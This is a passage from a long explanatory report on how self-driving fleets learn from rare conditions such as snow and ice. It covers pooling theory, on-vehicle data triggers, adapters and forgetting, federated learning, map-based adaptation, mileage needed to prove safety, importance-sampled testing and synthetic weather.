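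A developer doesn't need to know R² to use the result. Chen and colleagues suggest training both kinds of model, testing them and deploying whichever has the lower error. For a rare condition, however, the developer has to set aside some of the few local recordings for the test, and a handful of storms may not be enough to identify the better model.

### Which places belong in the pool?

A fleet also has to decide which places to learn from. *Sufficiency-principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (2025) describes not knowing which sources are informative as a core challenge, because adding similar sources reduces variance but dissimilar ones can cause negative transfer.

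Suppose two other cities have recorded 4,000 stops each, averaging 50 metres in one and 56 in the other. A developer knows that a new region matches one of them exactly, but not which one. Four local stops average 53 metres, which is equally close to both cities' averages. The developer can choose this midpoint as the estimate, with a squared error of 9. Knowing the right city would reduce the squared error to about 0.025.

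Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, prove that this problem can be unavoidable with two or more outside sources. With only one, a method can do about as well as if it knew the bias, apart from logarithmic factors. If a fixed number of sources have n examples each, the target has n₀ examples and the model has d adjustable numbers, the worst-case error can be about n/(d·n₀) times that of a developer who knows the bias, when that ratio is greater than one.

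The factor grows with n because more outside data help the informed developer without harming the uninformed one. In the example, the midpoint's error of 9 is still much lower than the 25 expected from four local stops alone.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, obtained a more pessimistic result for yes-or-no decisions. They made an assumption that favors pooling, that the same decision rule is best for every source and for the target, so the sources differ only in how informative they are about that rule. Even so, when the right answers are noisy and there are enough sources with very few examples each, no method using only the data can guarantee better results than the target's own examples would allow. A method that is also given the sources' ranking by relevance can reach any desired accuracy.

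For example, cars might record whether drivers brake before a wet-looking bridge when the temperature is just above freezing. Each driver crosses three times. Twenty drivers know the bridge and always make the right choice, while 8,000 do little better than guess. About 1,000 of the guessers will make the right choice all three times by luck, and about 1,000 will make the wrong one all three times. The difference between those two numbers typically varies by about 45, which is enough to hide the effect of the 20 drivers who know the bridge. A developer who could identify those 20 would immediately know the right choice.

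The result doesn't cover every decision. Hanneke and Kpotufe found that pooling everything is close to optimal when the right answer is nearly always clear and the same rule is best everywhere. Stopping for a pedestrian in plain view is probably such a case, but choosing a speed on a road that may be icy probably isn't. They also found that the best pool can depend on the target, because one source's data may be more useful for another than the reverse. Minneapolis has warm, dry days as well as snow, so its recordings may be more useful for Phoenix than Phoenix's are for Minneapolis in January.

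The original proof applies only to sources with very few examples, fewer than three each at a moderate noise level. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, extended the impossibility result to any number of examples per source. But at the same noise level, their construction needs ten billion sources when each has ten examples, far more than the number of cars in any fleet. It isn't known whether a similar result holds for realistic numbers. Their theorem rules out a method that always finds the best pool from data alone, but it doesn't show that an actual fleet will fail to find a good one.

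In all these papers, the remedy is information about the sources beyond the examples themselves. Chakraborty and Maity show that it helps to know how the sources rank by bias, or to know that they fall into a few clusters. A car company has such information because it can record the temperature, gradient, tyres and road surface for each drive. The ranking can be rough. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's method, swapping two sources of similar relevance does little damage, and errors matter most when they put a source on the wrong side of the cut-off.

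### What changes with deep networks?

Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks, whose loss functions have many low points. Two networks can also have very different weights and drive identically, so the distance between their weights is a poor measure of how much two cities differ. Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem can apply to a network that makes yes-or-no decisions, but it describes the worst case. Hanneke and Kpotufe also explicitly leave out settings where the tasks share an underlying structure.

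Driving tasks share structure, so a network can learn from the whole fleet to recognise cars, kerbs and snow. It can still respond differently in different places. In the braking example, the pooled estimate was biased because it was the same for every region. A network that receives the temperature, gradient and country as inputs can give 50 metres for one road and 80 for another. Its bias is then only the part of the regional difference that those inputs don't explain.

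Shared features can also make a small number of local recordings more useful. In Chakraborty and Maity's formula, the variance of a purely local estimate is proportional to d/n₀, the number of values to estimate divided by the number of local examples. Suppose a model has 1,000 adjustable values, and pooled data can determine 990 of them because they are the same everywhere. Only 10 are left to estimate locally, so with 100 local examples the ratio falls from 10 to 0.1. Real networks aren't this tidy, but the calculation suggests why a little local data can be enough to adapt a system that has learned most of its skills elsewhere. It is also consistent with Wayve's reports of gains in every country from a single pooled model.

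The network still needs examples to learn how its response should depend on the context. An input indicating ice is of little use if the network has trained on almost no recordings of icy roads.

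## How can one fleet's data yield local specialists?

A recording of an icy road can improve a model only if the car saves and sends it and the developer's software finds it among millions of others. The developer also has to make the model apply what it learns from such recordings in the right places, so that lessons from Denver in January don't change how it drives in Phoenix.

### From the car to the cloud and back

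Data selection starts in the car because a fleet produces far more data than it can send. A car with eight cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video a second, would generate 18 gigabytes in an hour of driving. Ten thousand such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce 180 terabytes daily. Filtering on the vehicle reduces bandwidth and storage use, whereas filtering after recording uses more of both and adds to labelling costs, according to *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026).

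Cars use triggers to decide which clips to save. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) divides these triggers into several types. Rule-based triggers respond to raw signals such as sudden deceleration, and semantic triggers respond to something the software recognises in the image. Error-based triggers respond to a difference between expected and actual behaviour. One example is shadow mode, in which the software plans in the background while a person drives, and the car saves a clip when the plan differs from what the driver does. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends using shadow mode around emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters.

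Careful local driving may not set off many of these triggers. A driver who knows that a bridge freezes slows down well before it and crosses gently, so the car's signals look ordinary. Shadow mode would flag the crossing only if the software had planned to go faster. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a later filter with a similar weakness, in which a vision-language model scores clips from 1 to 10. A rare object isn't enough for a high score unless the car reacted to it, for example by braking. Clips with a noteworthy condition but no reaction score 3 or 4. This is a sensible way to find dramatic events, but a learned driver also needs calm crossings of icy bridges to imitate.

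Fixed triggers also treat the thousandth hard stop on a dry motorway like the first. Reis and colleagues propose comparing each new clip with a running summary of the dataset and a target for its contents. Suppose the developer wants 500 clips of ice from each region, and has 500 from Minneapolis but only 12 from Denver. A Minneapolis car would then discard its next icy clip and a Denver car would keep it. The researchers leave testing this on real vehicles to future work.

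According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, clips uploaded for fleet learning can be several megabytes each, and its cars collect them only in limited scenarios and only if the owner opts in. Battery power and connectivity can restrict the data further, and a recording may miss part of an event. Poor phone coverage on mountain roads could make these losses worse where snow is most common.

In the cloud, engineers search the pool for more clips like those that caused trouble. They often use embeddings, lists of numbers that a network calculates so that similar scenes get similar lists. *AXE* (2026) describes a team that chose 1,400 clips from 10,000 labelled ones in an NVIDIA dataset. The team looked for scenes that were unlike its existing training data or close to scenes where its model had failed, and also used motion data and visual inspection.

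Another method, from *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scores rarity directly. Each element of a scene gets a score of about log(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number that contain the element. With natural logarithms, a snowplough in 20 of 200,000 images scores 9.2, and a car in 150,000 of them scores 0.3. The method ranks images by the sum of these scores, with a correction for long lists of objects. It can score only the elements that an image's description mentions. If the labelling software describes black ice as wet asphalt, the image gets a low score, and an embedding may make the same mistake.

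The chosen clips then need labels. In *AdaptAV* (2026), a cloud model called the oracle supervises the retraining of the car's own detector. The detector, first trained on Waymo's public dataset, did very badly on another collection of drives, but continuous retraining raised its average precision to nearly 60 per cent. However, the detector can only learn from what the oracle detects, so retraining won't help it find cars that the oracle misses in fog.

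Waymo has a different difficulty, because most of its mileage now comes from cars with no human driver to imitate. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo tests the improvements in a simulator, where the Critic checks them again, and releases the new version only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. It also uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that can run in the car. This process can miss a local event if the Critic doesn't flag it as a mistake, as may happen when a car crosses ice too fast but doesn't slide.

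The release test is the last chance to catch an update that has lost a local skill, and it can miss the loss. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) imitated a series of software updates by retraining two planners on one type of scenario after another. For one planner, PlanTF, an open-loop check would have approved 6 of 12 final versions, although all 12 scored lower than the original in closed-loop tests. They recommend also counting the scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails. In one run, PlanTF failed 19 of the 32 scenarios it had previously passed, and newly passed only 4 others.

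Such a count protects snow driving in Denver only if the test includes enough snow driving from there. Li and colleagues estimate that detecting a change of 0.05 in their driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, would take 63 to 90 scenarios per group, depending on the planner. Few cities will have that many recorded scenarios from separate snowstorms.

Losses compound at each step. If the fleet makes 1,000 icy crossings, the triggers catch a fifth of them, half of those clips upload and the search finds 30 per cent of the uploaded clips, only 30 reach the training set. These percentages are illustrative, but a better trigger may help as much as a much larger fleet.

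### Ways to specialise

Developers can adapt a shared system to a place or condition in several ways, which differ in what the whole fleet shares.

| Method | What the fleet shares | What is specific to a place or condition | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context input | One network | A label or measurement, such as city or temperature | The label is new or the measurement is wrong |
| Fine-tuning or adapters | The original network | New or additional weights | The model forgets other conditions |
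| Mixture of experts | Some layers and a router | Separate parts of the network | The router picks the wrong expert |
| Federated learning with a personal part | Most of the weights | A few weights and all the recordings | Averaging suits the majority |
| Map or place memory | Software that reads the record | A record of each road | The road has changed |

### Telling the model where it is

A single network can respond differently to the same image in different places if it also receives the location as an input. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents AnyD, a planner that receives the city's name along with the camera image, speed and navigation command. AnyD learns 512 numbers for each city and uses them to strengthen or weaken 512 image features before it plans the path. Its other weights are the same in every city.

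AnyD was trained on public data from 11 cities. Its average path error over the next 2.5 seconds was 1.05 metres, compared with 1.16 for the same basic planner without the city label, and the error fell in all 11 cities. Attaching the label to the image features in a simpler way gave an error of 1.14 metres, so it matters how the network uses the label. Changes to the training loss also produced part of AnyD's gain.

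In CARLA tests that added left-hand traffic and differences between towns, AnyD had a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an older planner without the city input. The two planners also differed in design, so the city input may not explain the whole gain. In another example, AnyD yielded to a "Pittsburgh left", the local custom of letting an oncoming driver turn left as the light goes green.

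A model that uses city labels has no learned values for a city outside its training data, and the label "Denver" is the same in July and January. Temperature, gradient and estimated grip would be better inputs for winter driving, because a new town can have the same conditions as towns in the pooled data.

Physical measurements can make good inputs. In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) gave a driving model each vehicle's size, mass, wheelbase and engine data, and trained it on 27 vehicles in the CARLA simulator. It scored 78.2 out of 100 on those vehicles, compared with 19.3 for a model trained on one car and transferred unchanged. On 31 unfamiliar vehicles, the adapted model scored 63.0 and the single-car model scored 28.8.

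Their inputs don't include tyre friction. A developer could add it in the same way, but a car's mass barely changes during a drive, whereas its grip can change at the next corner. The car would need a new estimate whenever the grip changed, and a wrong one could make it drive too fast.

### Local training and the risk of forgetting

Fine-tuning stores the local skill in the network's weights. The simplest version updates all the weights, so each region needs its own copy of the whole model. Adapters are small added modules that the developer trains while leaving the original network unchanged. A popular kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 16,384, about 6 per cent as many.

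Specialising a model risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys older skills. Mao and colleagues found that one vision-language model fine-tuned on driving data overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised. Updating all the weights caused severe forgetting when the data changed. With LoRA, models forgot less but learned the driving tasks less well.

Li and colleagues found that adapters don't always protect a planner. They updated each planner on seven groups of recordings in turn. The table gives the average closed-loop score in one series of updates.

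| Version | Diffusion Planner | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.823 | 0.528 |
| All weights updated | 0.538 | 0.258 |
| Adapters only | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.454 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.832 | 0.406 |

Replay mixes a few old examples into each new round of training, here 512 from every completed group. Gradient projection removes the part of each weight change that would most affect earlier skills. Both methods kept Diffusion Planner from collapsing, but neither made it measurably better than the original. On a panel about 11 times larger, both versions scored slightly below the original, at 0.820 and 0.829 compared with 0.851.

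Most of Diffusion Planner's collapse came from training on one group, labelled "stationary", which came last in this series. When other groups followed it, training on them largely undid the damage. This should concern developers who update a fleet every few weeks, since they could release a model just after it has trained on a harmful batch. However, the groups were types of scenario rather than regions, and one unusual choice in the training procedure may have contributed to the collapse.

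Replay also protects only the kinds of driving included in it. The researchers kept one group, high-speed driving, out of the updates altogether. Even with replay, Diffusion Planner's path error in that group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, although a technical change at the first update may explain part of the rise. Driving in snow could get worse in the same way during a summer of updates unless the developer keeps winter recordings in the replay set.

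Giving each region a separate adapter would prevent Phoenix's updates from overwriting Denver's, because the shared network stays unchanged. Denver's adapter could still forget how to handle snow between April and October.

### Experts for different conditions

A mixture of experts contains several specialised parts, called experts, and a router that weights their outputs. If expert k outputs f_k(x) and has weight w_k(x), the result is the sum of w_k(x)·f_k(x) over all experts. One expert might handle clear roads and another fog, while both use the same early layers to recognise vehicles. AnyD works somewhat like this, with three parallel parts whose weights depend on the city and the image, so its CARLA score is the closest we have to a driving result for this approach.

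Mao and colleagues built a system that selects among "driving experts" according to cues such as visibility and traffic density. It adapts the model's prompt without changing the original weights. They report better results, with less forgetting, at describing driving scenes, answering questions and naming important objects, but these results don't show whether a car would drive better.

Using separate experts can also make a shortage of data worse. If 100 hours of snow driving are split among ten regional experts, each gets ten hours on average. It would make more sense to train one snow expert on data from every snowy region. The router would still have to recognise the condition, and if it misclassifies black ice as rain, it will choose the wrong expert for a dangerous road.

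### Keeping the recordings in the car

In federated learning, a server sends the shared model to each client, such as a car or a city. The client trains it on local data and returns only the updated weights. The server averages the weights from all clients and repeats the process. In a personalised version, some weights stay on the client.

The usual average gives more influence to clients with more data. Suppose training on a warm city's 9,000 examples would raise a weight by 0.10, while training on a snowy town's 1,000 examples would lower it by 0.30. The shared weight then rises by 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06, which is the wrong direction for the town. A personal part can correct this only if it can change the behaviour that depends on that weight.

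Zhu and colleagues tested this with their 11 cities as clients. Each city kept its location numbers private and shared the other weights. Simple averaging gave a path error of 1.20 metres, compared with 1.05 metres for central training. FedDyn, a more elaborate algorithm that adjusts each client's training to reduce conflicts, reduced the error to 0.98 metres.

Results varied widely around that average. Compared with central training, the error in Phoenix fell from 0.98 metres to 0.62, but it rose from 1.16 to 1.50 in Austin and from 1.31 to 1.54 in Palo Alto. A company that chose its training method by the average alone would have increased its error in Austin by 29 per cent. The test was open-loop, so it is unclear how much the driving itself would have changed.

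### Remembering the road

A car can also drive better on a street by using a record of earlier drives there, without changing the weights of its driving model. The driver-assistance supplier Mobileye (2026) runs one of the largest such systems, REM. Front cameras in customers' cars record features such as kerbs, crossings and the paths that people usually drive. The cloud combines these records and sends cars information on lanes, signals and comfortable speeds. Mobileye says that more than 8 million vehicles contributed data from 34 billion miles in a year, and that REM covers over 95 per cent of public roads in the United States and Europe.

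Mobileye says the cars send only about 10 kilobytes of data per kilometre, because software in the car extracts the features and discards the images. At that rate, the average contributing car would send about 70 megabytes a year.

One planned use of the map is keeping to the lane on unmarked roads, which could also help when snow covers the markings. But Mobileye's announcement gives figures for coverage, not driving performance. Average speeds can also hide the effect of snow. If drivers do 50 km/h on 95 per cent of days and 30 km/h on the snowy 5 per cent, the average is 49 km/h, which would be a poor guide in a snowstorm. The map would need to store separate speeds for snowy and dry conditions, and separate paths for when snowbanks narrow the road.

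Other researchers store learned features instead of kerbs and lanes. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2022), You, Luo and colleagues gave a lidar detector features from earlier passes through the same place, which helped it find distant and partly hidden objects. *Neural Map Prior* (2023), by Xiong, Liu and colleagues, describes a shared map of camera features that each new drive updates. Cars combine it with their current view to work out where the lanes and crossings are. Both projects tested perception on recorded drives, so neither measured how much the stored features improve driving. Fresh snow could make these features misleading by changing the shapes and colours of the scene.

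### Learning a city from its map

NOMAD, the method in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, adapts a planner to a new city without any recordings of people driving there. It needs only a lane-level map and general facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

The main test moved a planner from Boston to Singapore:

1. The researchers trained a planner to imitate people driving in Boston.
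2. They cut the Singapore map into segments and generated eight traffic scenes for each, giving every car a starting point and a goal. This made 25,600 scenes.
3. In each scene, copies of the planner controlled all the cars and learned from the results, which is called self-play. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal, and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. A penalty discouraged the planner from abandoning the habits it had learned in Boston.

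The reward alone would allow odd driving, because a car gets full marks for reaching its goal however jerkily it drives. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a)/π(a)).

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the Boston planner gives to action a, and π(a) is the new planner's. Suppose there are two actions and the Boston planner chooses the first 90 per cent of the time. If the new planner chooses that action half the time, D is 0.37. If it does so only 9 per cent of the time, D is 1.85. The researchers multiplied D by 0.08, so the new planner could still depart from the Boston planner's choices where Singapore's roads made that worthwhile, such as by driving on the left.

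The researchers tested the planners in simulation on 800 recorded Singapore scenes of nine seconds each. The Boston planner reached its goal in 42 per cent of runs. The best versions of NOMAD reached it in 87 to 94 per cent, depending on how much weight the researchers gave to realistic driving. A planner trained to imitate 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore reached it in 55 per cent, though far more recordings might have helped.

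| Outcome in Singapore | Boston planner | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reach the goal | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Of which: left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Of which: collided | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Of which: only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |

The three causes add up to more than the total for the Boston planner because some runs involved both a collision and leaving the road. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, as one would expect from practice on the right map.

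Other versions of the experiment support that explanation. Extra self-play in Boston improved driving in Singapore much less than self-play in Singapore did, so the local map mattered. A system trained from scratch by self-play in Singapore reached nearly every goal but drove less like a person, so the imitation stage helped make the driving humanlike. Adding local recordings to self-play improved results only slightly more.

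This is strong evidence that a planner can learn a city's road layout from a map. The evidence about traffic is weaker, because the same planner controlled every moving vehicle in the main test, whereas real drivers have different habits. The researchers also acknowledge that a map leaves out much of the local driving culture.

NOMAD can't train a car to drive in snow. The simulator gives the planner the positions of nearby vehicles, so fog never hides one, and it moves each car exactly as the planner specifies, so the tyres never slip. A better simulator could include both effects, but the map doesn't contain the values it would need. A street's shape and gradient stay the same for years, but its friction coefficient can fall from 0.8 to 0.1 overnight and rise again after a gritting lorry passes.

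### One global driver or local tuning?

Wayve argues for a single global model, with no regional fine-tuning or region-specific code. Its own vehicles collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and carmakers and other fleets added smaller amounts. Wayve calls this "federated learning", but by its own description it combines the datasets to train one model, which is ordinary pooling.

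Waymo also prefers a shared system but leaves more room for local work. In every new city, it compares the car's driving with an established baseline and looks for local peculiarities, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). It then refines the software "as needed", and says each city requires less refinement than the last. The refinements go into regular software releases, so a fix for one city can reach the others. Waymo (2022) said it wanted to carry lessons between cities "without overfitting our technology to a single territory".

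The 2025 claim covered the warm cities of Miami, Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Within seven months, flooding had stopped the service in the three Texas cities. A comparison with a baseline can easily miss a local hazard that doesn't occur during the test period. Waymo's approach to Denver is better suited to rare weather because, as Quartz (2026) reported, the company first prepared its software by driving in other wintry regions.

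One global model is easier to test and update than dozens of local ones, and Wayve's reported gains in several countries suggest that using one needn't reduce local performance. Local tuning makes the most sense where the same inputs require different actions in different places and the developer can't measure what differs. If the car can measure it, giving the model that measurement as an input is usually better, because data from icy streets in Denver then helps the model drive on icy streets in Detroit. Neither company has published a comparison of its shared system with a locally tuned version in snow.

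### What keeps fleets from pooling everything

Bandwidth and privacy concerns push developers to upload less data, which limits what models can learn from the pooled data. Mobileye gives both as reasons for not uploading raw images. The small packets it uploads are enough to locate a kerb, but nobody can use them to retrain a detector that missed a cyclist in fog, because they don't contain the image. Federated learning also avoids uploading the image, but engineers then can't inspect it to find out what went wrong.

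National law can prevent a carmaker from pooling data across borders. China's rules on automotive data, in force since October 2021, require companies to store "important data" within the country and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. This includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, as most city driving footage does. A foreign carmaker can still bring its model to China and fine-tune it there, but it may never be able to use snow footage from Harbin to improve its cars in Minneapolis.

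Competition divides the data further. Tesla lets owners share their car's data with another company where the law gives them that right, but it forbids the recipient from using the data to develop competing products. Suppliers can combine some of the data that carmakers hold separately. Five of the world's ten largest carmakers contribute to Mobileye's pool, and Wayve combines recordings from several partners. Rival robotaxi companies have less reason to cooperate, since rare recordings are part of their advantage. If four companies each record five snowstorms in a city, with no overlap, they have data on twenty storms between them, but each can train on only five.

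## Can simulation make up for conditions that are rarely met?

Even a very large fleet may drive too few miles in heavy snow to train a driving system for those conditions or to establish how safely its cars handle them. Developers therefore use simulators to test controllers in snow and to produce more snowy training data. Knowing how many real miles simulated tests would replace makes it easier to judge how much they could help.

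### How many miles would prove a car safe in snow?

Suppose a car has the same small probability, F, of causing a death in every mile, and the miles are independent. Its probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−Fn). After a clean record, a tester can rule out any F that would have made that record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting exp(−Fn) to 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate F is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

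*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would require about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

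Only miles driven in snow count towards the same proof for snow, so a fleet that does 1 per cent of its driving in snow needs 100 times as many miles in total. The table applies the rule of three to Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a failure | Total miles if 1 per cent are snowy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 27.5 billion |
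| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 390 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 160 million |

Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*, and had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. In late October, Sina Auto reported that the head of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, had put the total above 300 million. At that pace, roughly 100 million miles every eight months, Waymo would need about 180 more years to reach 27.5 billion.

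The total for injuries looks much more achievable, but few of Waymo's miles were in snow. Its June figures cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, none of which has snowy winters. In 2025 Waymo had only tens of thousands of miles in snow. Fifty thousand snowy miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below 6,000 per 100 million miles, a limit about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes.

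Tesla owners had driven more than 8 billion miles with the supervised FSD system by February 2026. If 1 per cent of those miles were in snow, that would be 80 million miles, still too few to estimate a death rate reliably. Drivers were also supervising the system, so miles without a crash are evidence about the driver and the software together.

These totals depend on several assumptions. Miles from the same storm aren't independent, which raises the number needed. A software update can change the failure rate, so miles driven with an old version may not count fully. The table also uses the average human death rate, although a fairer comparison would use the human rate in snow. If people have twice as many deaths per mile in snow, the fleet needs half as many snowy miles to show that it matches them. A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million snowy miles to about 435 million.

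A contributor to the safety engineers' mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that the RAND calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. The many precautions engineers take before a car drives in public justify some confidence in it. If they are 90 per cent confident that a car matches the human death rate in snow, and the only alternative is a rate ten times as high, then 27.5 million snowy miles without a death, a tenth of the number in the table, should raise their confidence to 99 per cent. But this result depends on the initial 90 per cent, and in snow much of the evidence for that figure would have to come from closed courses and simulation.

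### Making dangerous events more common

A simulator can run only in snow, so testers can skip the 99 per cent of miles without it. Most snowy miles are also uneventful, so testers use importance sampling, which means making dangerous events more common in the test and then correcting for the change. If a simulated trip x has probability P(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the test, a crash on that trip counts as P(x)/q(x) crashes.

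Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 100,000, and the driverless car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is then one per million trips. A tester makes the other car cut in on half of the simulated trips, so each resulting crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,000 simulated trips there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The crashes have a total weight of 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives the true rate of one crash per million trips.

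The correction works only if the tester knows how often drivers cut in on real roads. The test must also include every event that could cause a crash, because an event that never occurs in the simulator adds nothing to the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the cars around the test vehicle to create dangerous situations. These cars mostly behave like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a learned probability.

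On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within about 30 per cent took 190 million 400-metre tests in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The driverless car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but after reweighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from ordinary traffic. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was 940-fold.

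Feng and colleagues also put a real Lincoln car on two test tracks and had it react to simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one. With ordinary traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million tests, over 100,000 times as many.

With a speed-up of 2,000, the 275 million snowy miles shrink to about 140,000, which a computer can easily simulate. Making the simulation accurate is harder. Feng and colleagues showed that their method gives the same answer as ordinary simulated traffic, but that answer holds for real roads only if the simulated traffic is realistic. They varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. They say that adding weather would require large amounts of real data, so the shortage of snow recordings affects testing as well as training.

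### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from, even when the training data contain some. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem. Training computes a small change to the network's weights from each example and applies the average. If only a share ρ of the examples contain useful information about danger, the changes from the rest cancel out on average but add noise to the result.

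Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance of this average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if training ignored the uninformative examples, where ρ is the share of examples that are informative. If one example in 1,000 is informative, ordinary training therefore needs at least 1,000 times as many examples at each step for the same precision. They call this growth exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten.

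The theorem assumes that uninformative examples produce changes to the weights as large as informative ones do. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the weights are still close to random. The effect is probably weaker once a network drives well in ordinary conditions, because examples from those conditions then produce small errors and small changes.

Feng and colleagues' experiment supports the basic idea. In one version, they trained surrounding cars solely to cause crashes and discarded the 99.3 per cent of time steps when no crash was near. Training on the remaining 0.7 per cent worked, whereas training on all the time steps made no progress.

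The same approach is harder to apply to a car learning to drive, because the developer has to know which moments matter. An earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), points out that training needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the model can learn which actions avoided a crash. In snow, an early and gentle slowdown may prevent even the near miss, which makes the slowdown hard to find.

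The 2022 version also explains why importance sampling becomes unreliable in long, busy scenes. A trip's weight is the product of the weights of its changed decisions. Suppose each decision's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 1. The variance of the product is about 8 after ten changed decisions and about 5 billion after 100, so a few trips can determine the whole estimate. Feng and colleagues limit this by changing only a few decisions on each trip. Gradually varying snow over a whole drive might require changing many more.

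Liu and Feng suggest three remedies. Developers can collect, generate or make better use of rare data, build models that reason better from few examples, or make dangerous situations less common. They note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, which suggests the second is possible. Waymo already uses the third when it suspends service before a storm.

Later work has tried to make simulations of dangerous traffic more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which searches records of real crashes for those that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic. Records of winter crashes could guide simulations of driving in snow in the same way, if they include enough detail about the road and the vehicles' movements.

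Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a two-part test that an independent tester can run without access to the software. The first part resembles a driving test, with set manoeuvres at different levels of risk. The second uses reweighted traffic to estimate the crash rate, and also counts crashes between other vehicles, such as one caused by the driverless car braking suddenly.

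Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90 per cent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They reasonably use it to argue for testing ordinary skills as well as rare cases. But the figure is poor evidence that snow matters little, because driverless-car companies mostly keep their cars off snowy roads.

### Adding weather to clear recordings

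The easiest way to get more foggy training data is to add fog to clear images. Given the distance to each object, software can use Koschmieder's law to calculate how much contrast the fog would remove. The original labels remain correct because adding fog doesn't change where the objects are.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes a method that sets the brightness of synthetic fog using an analysis of more than 2,000 real foggy images. It studies training a detector on this fog before adapting it to real fog. This order makes sense because real foggy datasets are rare and small, so it saves the real images for correcting the simulation's errors.

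Snow is harder to add to images. One method in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) overexposes bright parts of the image to imitate settled snow, and another draws snowflakes over the image. Neither reproduces snowbanks narrowing the road or snow covering dark asphalt and lane markings.

The same paper tests models on ACDC, a public collection of real road images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Training on real images from one condition generally improved results most in that condition, but snowy and rainy images helped more in fog than foggy images did. A model trained on clear and snowy images scored 51.4 in fog and 44.5 in snow. The pattern was more complicated for generated images. Artificial weather may help most in a condition it wasn't meant to imitate, so developers need to test each kind on several kinds of real weather.

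Developers should judge generated snow by how much it improves performance on real snow rather than by how convincing it looks, because realistic-looking images don't guarantee better detection. Panwar and colleagues found that standard image-quality scores failed to predict how well a detector would work after software had removed fog from the images.

Some experiments test planning, not just detection. *FrozenDrive* (2026) describes a generator that turns ordinary scenes into night, rain or snow from a text prompt. The researchers added its night and rain images to the training data of SparseDrive, the planner from the Boston and Singapore tests, and report better planning in those conditions. For snow, they present sample images.

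The Volkswagen experiment described earlier is better evidence of a gain on a real road. Retraining with artificial image effects helped the car cope with real raindrops, mud and low sun. But the experiment included no real snow or fog, so it doesn't show how much such effects would help in a snowstorm.

### Varying the grip

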